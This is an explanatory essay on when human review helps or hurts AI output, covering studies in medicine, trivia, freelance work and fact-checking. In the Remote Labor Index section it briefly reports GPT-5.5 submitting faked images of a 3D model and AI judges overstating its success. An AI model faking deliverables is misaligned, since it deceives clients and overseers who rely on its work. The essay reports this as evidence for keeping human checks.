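A reviewer who is less accurate than the AI overall may still have information the AI lacks, as in Meehl's case of the broken leg. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) model how much this helps in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*. In their model, a person and an AI each have a set of clues about a yes-or-no question, and the sets may overlap. The pair's accuracy depends on how much information the AI has, how much the two sets overlap, and how the person combines them.

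Many people combine them badly. Like the radiologists who counted one shadow on the lung twice, they treat the AI's evidence as entirely new.

A simplified version of the model shows the effect. A person has five clues, each pointing to the right answer 70% of the time, and goes with the majority. The AI does the same with its own clues, choosing at random if they are evenly split. It also tells the person how many of its clues point to each answer, and the person adds these to their own count without checking for duplicates.

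| The AI's clues | AI alone | Person alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of the person's five | 70% | 84% | 82% |
| Two new ones | 70% | 84% | 87% |
| All five of the person's and four new ones | 90% | 84% | 88% |

In the first row, the two shared clues count double, so if both are misleading, they outweigh the other three even when those three are right. With an AI that had no clues, the person would have stayed at 84% accuracy, so giving the AI two clues made it more accurate but lowered the pair's accuracy. A more capable AI gives the person more evidence to count twice, and if little of that evidence is new, the double counting does more harm than the new evidence does good.

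The AI in the second row is no more accurate, but both of its clues are new to the person, so the pair is more accurate than either alone. In the third row, the AI already has all of the person's clues. Adding the person's judgment only gives those clues extra weight, which lowers accuracy from 90% to 88%.

Kong and colleagues call these three outcomes impairment, complementarity and automation. Their full equations show that the more the person's clues overlap with the AI's, the narrower the range of AI accuracy in which the pair does best. Suppose someone is right 76% of the time alone and gives the AI's evidence full weight. If they already have half of the AI's clues, the pair beats both partners until the AI reaches about 82% accuracy. If they have nine-tenths of the clues, the pair does best only when the AI's accuracy is between about 74% and 77%. If they allowed correctly for the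 overlap, seeing the AI's evidence would never lower their average accuracy.

The researchers applied the model to ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then after seeing a chatbot's response. In the answers they analysed, workers with GPT-4o were right 85.1% of the time, against 88.4% for GPT-4o alone. Workers with a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8b, were right 79.5% of the time, against 78.7% for Llama alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

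Workers lost accuracy with GPT-4o mainly because they gave it a little over a quarter of the weight it deserved. Double counting doesn't explain the loss, because they already had only an estimated 7% of the AI's evidence. They had plenty of separate information, so having such information isn't enough for a person to add accuracy. The better AI also produced the better human-AI pair here, so the data don't confirm the prediction that a better AI can make people less accurate.

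### When the model catches up with what people know

Some early successes of human reviewers probably came from knowledge that the model lacked at the time but could have learned since. Recchia and colleagues study scalable oversight, the search for ways people can check AI systems more capable than themselves. In an influential 2022 experiment, Bowman and colleagues found that people who questioned a language model answered difficult questions better than the model alone or people without it. They suggested that strategies the participants reported, such as cross-examining the model, had helped.

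Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. They suggest that much of the success could be explained by a simpler strategy, in which people give their own answer if they know it and otherwise accept the model's. The pattern may also have arisen because people asked more about the questions they found hardest. But the simple strategy is enough to do better than either the person or the model alone, as long as people know some things that the model doesn't, and it requires no skill at spotting the model's mistakes.

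Recchia and colleagues then tested people on subjects they would know very little about. Each of 192 participants answered four two-option questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They could question a language model that answered three of the four correctly. People were right 55% of the time on their own, hardly better than guessing, and 71% of the time with the model, still below the model's 75%.

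The participants got the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions (37.5%) that the model had originally answered wrong. In 20 of those cases the model gave the correct answer this time, but in 40 the participant caught it contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. Judging from the overall score, participants also got wrong about 18% of the questions that the model had originally answered correctly. At those two rates, they would have improved on a model that was right less than about 68% of the time, but this model's accuracy was slightly higher than that.

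Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both options. They did better when the model was wrong, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

### Errors that people can recognise

People can sometimes recognise a right answer that they could not have come up with themselves. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, ran two trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked in teams with AI programs. For one type of question, each team agreed on an answer, saw the answers, explanations and confidence scores of two AI teammates, and then settled on a joint answer.

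| Who answered | Share right |
|---|---|
| Human players, before seeing the AI answers | 42.8% |
| One of the two AI programs, picked at random | 59.4% |
| The better AI answer on each question, picked with hindsight | 77.6% |
| Human players with both AI programs | 81.7% |

The third row counts a question as right if either program got it right, so no method of choosing between the two AI answers could have scored higher. The teams beat that score by about four points, even though the human players were much weaker than the programs on average. This is a clear exception to the pattern in the meta-analysis.

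The players kept 98.0% of their own right answers. When they were wrong and an AI was right, they adopted a right answer 94.4% of the time. On 81.2% of questions, at least one player or AI started with the right answer. The players' final score was slightly higher than that, so discussing the suggestions must sometimes have led them to a right answer that neither they nor the AIs had proposed.

For one question, players had to name the element midway between boron and fluorine. An AI program reasoned correctly but got the arithmetic wrong, and answered carbon with 93% confidence. The human players had already said nitrogen, the correct answer, and the other program agreed with them. Anyone who knows that boron is element 5 and fluorine is element 9 can check this in a few seconds. A physician can't check an unfamiliar treatment plan that quickly, which may be why so many physicians left out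 good recommendations.

The programs' confidence scores didn't help much with this. When players relied on them to revise an answer, they were right only about half the time, compared with 92.4% when they relied on their own knowledge. An explanation that cited specific clues in the question was a better guide. The players also improved with practice. When the two programs disagreed and one was right, teams chose the right one 27% of the time early on and 75% later. Teams could see how each program performed from round to round, the kind of feedback that Berger and colleagues found missing from most experiments.

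A program's agreement could still mislead the players. When they had a wrong answer and one program repeated it, they failed to adopt the other program's right answer 64.5% of the time. The best trivia players also weren't the best at using AI. One strong team ignored too much good advice, one weak team accepted too much bad advice, and teams in the middle had the best balance between the two.

The tournament suited human players in several ways. The question writers targeted known weaknesses of AI, such as wordplay and indirect cultural references, and the programs ran on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old. Trivia answers are also unusually easy to recognise, since the right one fits every clue. With a newer model, the players would probably have less to add.

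ChatBench gives some independent evidence that people can add accuracy by recognising the AI's errors. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that chose between the worker and the AI using only the worker's confidence and the AI's accuracy on that question. With GPT-4o, the rule followed the AI in 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the workers, and scored 2.6 points higher than they did. With the weaker Llama model, it scored 1.4 points lower than the workers. The researchers think the workers did better there because they could read the model's reasoning and notice when it was poor, which the rule could not do.

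### Work the AI still does badly

When AI fails often, a competent person can fix many errors and has few correct answers to change by mistake. *Remote Labor Index* (2025) introduced a test of work where AI often fails, using 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, such as architecture, animation and data analysis. An AI agent must complete each project from start to finish. Human judges compare the result with a professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report.

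The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November.

At that level the agent still fails on nearly six projects in ten. A reviewer who fixed half of the failures would raise the success rate even if they spoiled 70% of the good results. But fixing a failed animation may mean remaking most of it, and the index has no score for people working with the agents, so it doesn't show how much a reviewer would fix.

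The July update also gives a reason to keep human judges for this work. When the Center for AI Safety tested whether AI could take over the judging, the AI judges overstated GPT-5.5's success rate nearly threefold, 新智元 reports. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of its model, and only someone who opened the file and inspected the shape could tell.

AI is further along in programming, but people remain heavily involved. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The Chinese business site 虎嗅网's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026) reports that AI was making 91.3% of the company's code changes by September, but only 11.9% of requests to merge changes counted as fully autonomous, meaning a person had given the AI fewer than three instructions. In the other 88.1%, people set the direction, corrected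 the AI repeatedly or rewrote important parts themselves.

This is weaker evidence for review than it appears, because the figure does not measure whether corrections improved the code. An engineer who explains a task in three messages has steered the AI but may not have corrected anything. Extensive human involvement is also compatible with rapid progress. In November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

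An average for a whole profession can hide large differences between tasks. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's results for agents on its own research. The agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs, but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs OpenAI's models. A reviewer who fixes half of the failures must leave at least 87% of the successful training-run checks alone to avoid lowering the score. On the coding tasks, the same reviewer would raise the score even if they ruined every success.

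A model with high benchmark scores may still be unable to do a particular job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models, including the two that lead its overall index of AI capabilities, on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### Questions to ask about a task

An organisation can better decide whether to have a person review an AI's work by answering a few questions, preferably using its own cases.

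- **Who is right more often when working alone?** Score both on the same past cases, and use the prompt that the organisation would really use. If the reviewer is better, review will probably help. If the AI is far better, the remaining questions matter more.
- **What does the reviewer know that the AI doesn't?** A phone call with the client or an examination of the patient may count. If someone can type the information into the prompt, try that first, because the AI may use it better than the reviewer would.
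- **Can the reviewer check an answer without redoing the work?** A sum, a quotation or a program with good tests is easy to check. A forecast or a business strategy isn't.
- **Does the reviewer find out what happened?** Feedback is most useful when it comes soon and clearly shows whether the AI or the reviewer was right. A reviewer who never hears about the outcome can repeat the same bad override for years.
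- **When the reviewer changes an answer, how often is the change an improvement?** Keep the AI's original answers and count the fixes and breaks. This is the most direct test, but it needs a fair number of cases. If 40 changes contain 26 fixes and 14 breaks, the reviewer looks useful, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in twelve.
- **How old are the answers to these questions?** AI improves quickly, so a reviewer who was essential when the organisation last checked may now be correcting a much better system.

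## Ways of arranging review, compared

An organisation that keeps a reviewer still has to choose which cases the reviewer sees, whether the reviewer sees the AI's answer before or after giving their own, and who makes the final decision if the two differ. These choices can change the fix rate and the break rate, even with the same people and the same AI.

### Which opinion comes first

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared showing physicians the AI's opinion before and after they gave their own. They used the same six written cases and marking scheme as the 2024 trial with GPT-4. One group of 27 physicians read the opinion of a customised GPT-4 before giving their own. Another 43 first answered using conventional resources such as Google or PubMed. They then pasted the case and their answers into the AI, and could revise their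 answers after reading its reply. Both groups could also read the AI's synthesis of the two opinions, with a critique of each diagnosis.

| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians before seeing any AI opinion | 75% |
| Physicians, AI opinion second | 82% |
| Physicians, AI opinion first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The trial had no separate control group. The 75% comes from the first answers of the 43 physicians who later saw the AI's opinion, so part of their seven-point gain may be due to looking at the case again. The AI-alone score is based on only 30 answers, five per case, and neither group scored significantly below it.

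The three-point difference between the two orders could also be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9% higher. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in 40. But this was one of several comparisons, and Everett and colleagues call the whole trial exploratory.

When physicians answered first and then saw the AI's opinion, their scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12. But the AI's opinion was less independent in this group, because the AI had received the physician's answers and was influenced by them despite instructions to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them, compared with 3% when it had not. A hospital could avoid the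 problem by running the AI on the case alone and hiding the result until the physician has answered.

Physicians in the 2024 trial scored 16 points below the AI, while those in the Everett trial scored two to five points below it. Everett and colleagues credit their new workflow for the smaller gap. But a facilitator also showed every participant how to paste in the whole case, which would have removed much of the gap caused by how physicians prompt the AI. The participants were also more used to generative AI. Only 8% had never used it, compared with 32% in the 2024 trial.

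Other studies of review order are small. In *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026), five junior hormone specialists diagnosed difficult cases and then reviewed the output of an AI system that outperformed them. They corrected fewer than half of their wrong diagnoses (between 35% and 47%).

In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025), eight professionals marked brief awakenings in overnight sleep recordings. They counted the awakenings more accurately when they used the AI to check their finished work than when they had it from the start. But checking afterwards took longer, and most of them preferred having the AI from the start.

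These studies, and the mixed results on having reviewers form their own view first, give little reason to expect that changing the order alone will turn review that makes AI output worse into review that improves it.

### Separate answers and a tiebreaker

Reviewers who never see the AI's answer can neither ignore it nor defer to it. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, study an arrangement that keeps the answers separate, which they call a hybrid confirmation tree. For a yes-or-no question, it works like this:

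1. A person and the AI each answer without seeing the other's answer.
2. If they agree, their answer stands.
3. If they disagree, a second person answers, and that answer decides.

The tree corrects a wrong AI answer only if both people get the case right, and overrules a right one only if both get it wrong. Suppose each person is right 80% of the time and all errors are independent. The fix rate is then 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% and the break rate is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. The tree would raise a 90% accurate AI to 92.8% but lower a 98% accurate one to 95.4%.

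Real errors are not independent, so Berger and colleagues used data from ten earlier experiments, which covered 3,220 cases and more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people. Four experiments were about medical images, either of skin lesions or from colonoscopies. Three were about online reviews, and the other three were about deepfake videos, news headlines and predictions of whether offenders would be rearrested. For every case, the researchers combined the AI's answer with the unaided answers of each possible pair of people, then compared the results with what people decided after seeing the AI's advice.

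The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points. The average gain was 4.45 points.

People who saw the AI's advice mostly kept their own answers. When the AI disagreed with them and was right, they switched to its answer only 34% of the time, while tiebreakers chose the right answer 71% of the time. Keeping their own answers helped when the AI was wrong, because they rejected 80% of its wrong answers in disagreements. Tiebreakers rejected only 47%, because people and the AI tended to make the same mistakes on those cases.

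The tree still came out ahead because the AI was right in 77% of all cases, and also in most of the disagreements. In 1,000 cases with the average rates, the disagreements would end roughly as follows:

| Who settles a disagreement | Right answers where the AI was right (210 cases) | Right answers where the AI was wrong (130 cases) | Total right out of 340 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person who saw the AI's advice | 71 | 104 | 175 |
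| A second person, as tiebreaker | 149 | 61 | 210 |
| Nobody (always follow the AI) | 210 | 0 | 210 |

These counts are approximate because the averages come from separate estimates. They suggest that the tree's fix rate was lower than that of people with advice, but that its break rate was also lower, by enough to make up for this. They also suggest that the tree did about as well as the AI alone, averaged over the datasets. The tree reduced the loss where people with advice did worse than the AI, and added to the gain where they did better.

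The tree depends on people who can do the task. In one dataset, lay people spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time, barely better than guessing, while the AI was right 87% of the time. If their errors were independent, a tree built from these people and this AI would be right only about 70% of the time. Showing people the AI's answers along with either an explanation or the AI's accuracy worked better than the tree in three comparisons, all from this experiment.

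Skilled people are most useful as tiebreakers. When a high performer broke ties, the tree beat AI advice by 17 points if the first person was a low performer and by 5.6 points if the first person was also a high performer. A hospital could therefore have trainees answer first and ask a senior doctor only when a trainee and the AI disagree.

A tiebreaker had to decide about a fifth to a half of the cases, depending on the dataset. If each judgment costs $20 and people and the AI disagree a third of the time, tiebreakers add about $7 per case. If a right answer is worth $2,000 more than a wrong one, a gain of 4.45 percentage points is worth $89 per case, so under these assumptions the gain would far exceed the cost of the extra judgments.

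Nobody in these experiments knew they were breaking a tie. A real tiebreaker would probably realise the case was disputed, and might take more care or side with a colleague. Live tests would be needed to show whether the gain persists.

Some breast-screening programmes already use a related arrangement. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. Any case with an AI risk score above a set level went to a group discussion, even if neither radiologist had selected it. The AI could not dismiss a case that a radiologist had found suspicious. This triple reading did better than conventional reading.

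### Sending only the doubtful cases to people

Selective review sends people only the cases where the AI's confidence is low or the stakes are high. In a simple version, the AI outputs a probability that each answer is correct, and the organisation sets a threshold, perhaps 95%. Answers above the threshold go out without review, and a person checks the rest.

Suppose the AI is confident about 800 of 1,000 cases and gets 98% of them right. It is unsure about the other 200 and gets 60% of them right. The reviewer from the earlier examples, who fixes half of the errors and breaks 5% of the right answers, would have these effects:

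| Cases | Right before review | Fixed | Broken | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 confident | 784 | 8 | 39 | 753 |
| 200 unsure | 120 | 40 | 6 | 154 |

Reviewing every case raises the number of right answers from 904 to 907, while reviewing only the unsure cases raises it to 938 and takes a fifth of the time. The unsure cases may also be hard for people, so the real gain could be smaller. But even if the reviewer fixed only 30% of the errors in those cases, selective review would give 922 right answers.

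The weakness of this arrangement is that nobody checks the AI's confident mistakes. The trivia program that answered "carbon" with 93% confidence would have skipped review under a 90% threshold. In the example, only 16 confident errors go out uncorrected. But suppose a hospital buys a new scanner, and the AI's accuracy on the confident cases drops to 80% while its stated confidence stays the same. Then 160 wrong answers go out, and selective review gives only 794 right answers, compared with 842 if a person reviewed everything. Reviewers who see only the unsure cases would have no way of noticing the drop in accuracy.

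A simple precaution is to have people check a random sample of the confident answers too. In a sample of 100, they would expect to find about two errors before the scanner changed and 20 afterwards.

Expert checks can also help set the threshold. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) develops a method that uses expert evaluations to automate as much work as possible while limiting the error rate among the answers that go out. Factory inspection uses similar basic statistics. If experts check 150 randomly chosen answers above a threshold and find no errors, the organisation can be about 95% confident that fewer than 2% of such answers are wrong. This holds only while new cases resemble the ones the experts checked.

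Two of the researchers behind the chest X-ray experiment have since tested selective automation directly. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online experiment in which people judged whether claims were true. The registered plan, *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), called for 2,000 participants in the second round, each judging eight claims under each of several conditions. This let the researchers compare how the same people performed when given different information from the AI.

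People gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated their own accuracy rather than because they underestimated the AI. They also made less effort when the AI was confident, so they checked confident predictions less carefully but still relied on them too little.

In the 2025 version of the paper, the best policy was to automate the claims on which the AI was confident and give the rest to people, along with the AI's predictions. Showing people the predictions added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the claims this way. This makes sense, because a prediction contains little information when the AI's confidence is low.

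The radiology research had supported the same conclusion. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), unless radiologists could learn to avoid their errors in using the AI's predictions, it was usually best to give a case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist assisted by AI.

Results from online fact-checking may not carry over to work where a few confident errors could kill someone. Selective automation also gives reviewers fewer routine cases to practise on. In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Prasanna Tambe suggests taking the AI away from time to time to maintain people's skills.

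### Breast screening in Sweden

MASAI, a Swedish trial, used AI to decide how much human attention each mammogram received, with people still reading every one. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading, in which two radiologists examine every mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

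In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each examination scored 1 to 9, and two read each one scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and, for scores of 8 or higher, marks on suspicious areas.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
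| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Interval cancers are cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result, either before the next screening or within two years of the last one. They were the trial's main measure because a programme that saves time by missing cancers should have more of them. The rate was 12% lower with AI. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial ruled out, at the usual level of confidence, an increase of 20% or more. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large or advanced ones (38 against 48).

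The higher detection rate may not be entirely a benefit, because some of the extra cancers found might never have caused any harm. Others would presumably have appeared later, so finding them early may have helped. The published figures imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. The 1.4 extra detections far exceed the fall of 0.2 in interval cancers. It is somewhat reassuring that the share of invasive cancers detected rose, while the share of in-situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, did not clearly change.

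In the interim results, which covered the first 80,033 women, radiologists did 44.3% less reading, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. Double reading of 100 mammograms takes 200 readings. If 90 of them need only one reader, the total falls to 110, a 45% reduction, which is close to the 44.3% observed. The share of women with false alarms was 1.5% in both groups, *Augmentation or erosion?* reports.

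MASAI shows that one or two radiologists with AI can do at least as well as two radiologists without it. It had no AI-alone arm, so it does not show whether the radiologists improved on the AI's own judgment, and their fix and break rates are unknown. The trial also introduced the risk scores, the marks and the single reading together, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

Results from routine screening elsewhere are similar. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* describes a German study of 463,094 women. AI-supported screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without AI, while the share of women recalled for more tests hardly changed. In Denmark's programme, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 after it adopted AI, and the reading workload fell by a third. Neither study randomly assigned women to AI, so other differences between the groups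 may explain part of the gain.

### When the AI checks the clinician

At Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, the usual roles are reversed, so clinicians make the decisions and an AI system called AI Consult checks them. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the system. Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship rather than a medical degree.

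In the first version, clinicians had to click a button to get feedback. They did so in only about 60% of visits, and often ignored good advice. The second version runs automatically whenever a clinician finishes a section of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription. A green tick means the AI, GPT-4o, has found no problem. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the clinician may open or ignore. A red warning signals a possible danger, and the clinician has to acknowledge it before continuing but does not have to follow it.

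Deciding when to show a red alert took a lot of testing. At first, the system showed red alerts for so many gaps in patients' histories that clinicians might have started ignoring all of them. Penda relaxed the standard for histories but kept red alerts for missing vital signs, such as temperature and blood pressure, because clinicians need those measurements to choose tests and diagnose patients.

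Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the system. Independent physicians who read the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. Clinicians also seemed to learn from the system, as the share of AI-group visits that initially triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35% during the study. But the researchers came from Penda and OpenAI, which made the underlying model. The physicians also judged written records, so better note-taking may explain some of the apparent improvement in care.

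Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues later tested whether AI support benefited patients. Their randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, followed 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics in 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate slightly favoured AI, but the results are consistent with either a small benefit or a very small harm. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, co-author Alastair Denniston points out that many conditions treated in primary care get better anyway. Even much better decisions might therefore hardly change the failure rate.

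Expert reviewers found more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group's records. An expert panel also rated about 92% of 1,000 red alerts as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only 19.5% of the alerts, partly followed 57.3% and did not follow 23.2%. The panel considered the clinicians' response unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

Under-reliance does less damage in this arrangement than when a person reviews an AI's answer. If clinicians ignore a correct alert, the patient gets the care they would have received without AI. The danger is in following a bad alert, and the panel rated 4.2% of red alerts as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate.

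The AI's checks cost about $0.04 per patient, and the median consultation took 11 minutes in both groups. An AI check is therefore a cheap way to improve on what clinicians do now. But the clinician's answer remains the default, so if the AI is far better than the clinician, much of its advantage may be lost. Neither Penda study measured how well the AI would have done alone.

### The arrangements side by side

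None of these studies tested all the arrangements with the same people, cases and AI, so the table compares their likely effects rather than ranking them. Organisations can also combine arrangements. A hospital could send only doubtful cases to people and use a tiebreaker for those, or it could improve the AI's draft before anyone sees it. In tests by Bokov and colleagues, reports scored higher after several AI roles reviewed one another's opinions.

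| Arrangement | Fix rate | Break rate | People's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer first, then the person's | May fall if people defer to the AI | May fall for the same reason | One judgment per case |
| Person's answer first, then the AI's | May rise slightly | May rise slightly | One judgment and a possible revision |
| Separate answers, with a tiebreaker | Lower than with AI advice, because people and AI share some errors | Also lower, because tiebreakers usually back a right AI answer | About 1.2 to 1.5 judgments per case |
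| People review only the AI's unsure cases | Zero for confident errors | Zero for confident right answers | Only the unsure cases, plus a sample of the rest |
| AI decides between one reader and two | Not measured | Not measured | 44% less reading in the Swedish trial |
| AI checks the clinician | Does not apply, because the AI corrects the clinician's errors | Does not apply, but a bad alert can spoil a right decision | No second person |

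## The argument for removing the reviewer, premise by premise

If a reviewer costs money and lowers the score, an organisation may reasonably ask why it has one. The best argument for removing the reviewer deals with one task at a time:

1. On this task, AI alone scores higher than AI whose output a person reviews.
2. The score measures what matters.
3. The result holds in real use and for later models.
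4. The reviewer serves no other purpose.

Therefore, the organisation should remove the reviewer from this task.

Choi and Schwarcz come close to this conclusion when they suggest that removing people from some tasks may become worthwhile. Wu and colleagues take a milder view. They describe health systems moving clinicians from reviewing every output towards auditing the AI systems, partly because nobody can keep checking every case as the volume grows.

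The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest physicians' group in the United States, insists that people must stay in the loop and that AI cannot replace doctors (Axios, *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). The AMA and five specialty societies later objected to descriptions of AI as smarter than physicians, a day after the US health secretary praised AI second opinions (Littrell, *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed*, 2026). These groups represent people whose work is at stake, and some enthusiasts for autonomous AI sell it, so it is better to judge both sides by their reasons.

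### Whether AI alone really scores higher

Many studies don't test the choice an organisation faces. In the Minnesota exams and the first GPT-4 trial with physicians, the researchers wrote the prompts when the AI worked alone, while the participants wrote their own. A law firm that dismissed its lawyers but kept using their prompts would not get the score the AI got with the researchers' prompts.

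However, poor prompts can't explain every case. RareLens gave physicians its advice automatically, and they still did worse than the system alone. The physicians who edited g-AMIE's finished notes made its diagnoses worse more often than better. So AI alone does score higher on some tasks.

Even on those tasks, the argument considers only keeping the present form of review or having no review. Selective review may be better than either. An average result also doesn't apply to every reviewer. About a tenth of the bail judges outperformed the algorithm, and a court that removed all judges' discretion would also lose those judges' good overrides.

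### Average accuracy and rare severe errors

A reviewer can lower average accuracy and still reduce total harm. Suppose an AI advises on 1,000 patients and makes 20 errors, of which 19 cause mild harm and one would be fatal. A reviewer corrects the fatal error and four mild ones, but also turns 30 right answers into mildly harmful ones. If a mild error counts as 1 unit of harm and a fatal one as 100, the results are:

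| | AI alone | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 980 | 955 |
| Mild errors | 19 | 45 |
| Fatal errors | 1 | 0 |
| Total harm | 119 | 45 |

With the reviewer, accuracy falls from 98% to 95.5%, but total harm falls by more than 60%. A hospital that looked only at accuracy would remove the reviewer, even though the reviewer had saved a life.

Review removes one fatal error and adds 26 mild ones, so it reduces harm only if a fatal error counts for more than 26 mild ones. The NOHARM benchmark counts a severe error as 24 mild ones. At that weight, review would slightly increase total harm, from 43 to 45. But the weight covers severe harm in general, and a death may deserve a higher one.

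For review to reduce expected harm at a weight of 100, the reviewer must also have more than a 26% chance of catching the fatal error. The reviewer's own mistakes must also be mild. If one of the 30 spoiled answers proved fatal, total harm after review would be 144, more than without review.

Physicians might not catch the worst errors, because most of the AI systems' severe errors on NOHARM were omissions. A physician can see a dangerous dose on the page, but to notice a missing test, they have to think of it independently. Wu and colleagues point out that an incomplete answer from a trusted system looks the same as a complete one.

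Someone who wants to remove the reviewer can also answer this objection with a better score. NOHARM already weights errors by severity, and physicians with AI still scored below the leading models on it. This answer works well for errors common enough to turn up in a test. But if a fatal error occurs once in 1,000 cases, a 600-case trial has about a 55% chance of containing none, and researchers would need around 20,000 cases to expect 20. A severity-weighted score from an ordinary trial is therefore very weak evidence of how the AI or the reviewer handles such errors.

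### Missing context and unfamiliar cases

Written test cases contain most of the information the AI needs, but real patients' records often do not. Physicians answering electronic consultations often read further into the patient's chart, and NOHARM does not capture this step. To compensate, Wu and colleagues added clarifying details to the cases, which they acknowledge may have improved the scores of both models and physicians.

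Missing facts can reverse the result of a trial. Suppose an AI is right about 90% of patients whose records are complete, but only 30% of patients whose records lack a decisive fact, such as a medicine they buy without a prescription. Suppose also that a physician who has met the patients corrects 20% of the AI's errors when the record is complete and 80% when it isn't, and changes 5% of its right answers to wrong ones in both groups.

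| Patients | Right with AI alone | Right after review |
|---|---|---|
| 1,800 with complete records | 1,620 (90%) | 1,575 (87.5%) |
| 200 with a decisive fact missing | 60 (30%) | 169 (84.5%) |
| All 2,000 | 1,680 (84%) | 1,744 (87.2%) |

In a trial that used only complete records, this physician would lower the AI's accuracy by 2.5 points, but in the clinic the same physician raises it by 3.2 points. The gains and losses from review cancel out if about one patient in 23 has such a gap in their record.

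The natural reply is to give the AI the missing fact, which works well if whoever talks to the patient knows which facts matter. It works less well if the fact seems important only once they see the AI's answer, as when a physician reads a drug recommendation and remembers an allergy the patient mentioned in passing.

AI may also do worse when a case looks unfamiliar. On NOHARM, even irrelevant changes to a case, such as an extra item of medical history, lowered the models' scores. The scores of the clinical products that search medical references fell less than those of the general models. A model that scores well on one version of a case may therefore do worse on the next patient with the same problem.

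But people can miss failures on unfamiliar cases too. In the heart-sound experiment, few participants noticed that the AI had become unreliable, even when it was wrong every time. The business writer Mark Neely reports in *A human in the loop is not a control* (2026) that the researchers suggest organisation-level controls, which can be used to look for patterns across thousands of decisions.

Some arithmetic supports them. Suppose an AI's error rate rises from 10% to 20%. A physician who checks 20 answers a day would now expect four errors instead of two. Even if they recognised every error, they would have seen four or more on about one day in eight before the rise, so one such day is weak evidence that the AI has got worse. A hospital that checked 1,000 answers would expect 200 errors instead of 100, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

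Newer models generally strengthen the case for removal, because they make fewer errors for a reviewer to correct. But each new version may fail on different cases, so the organisation has to repeat its tests. Removing reviewers is also hard to undo. If an update makes the system worse, the reviewers may have moved to other jobs.

### Who answers for a mistake

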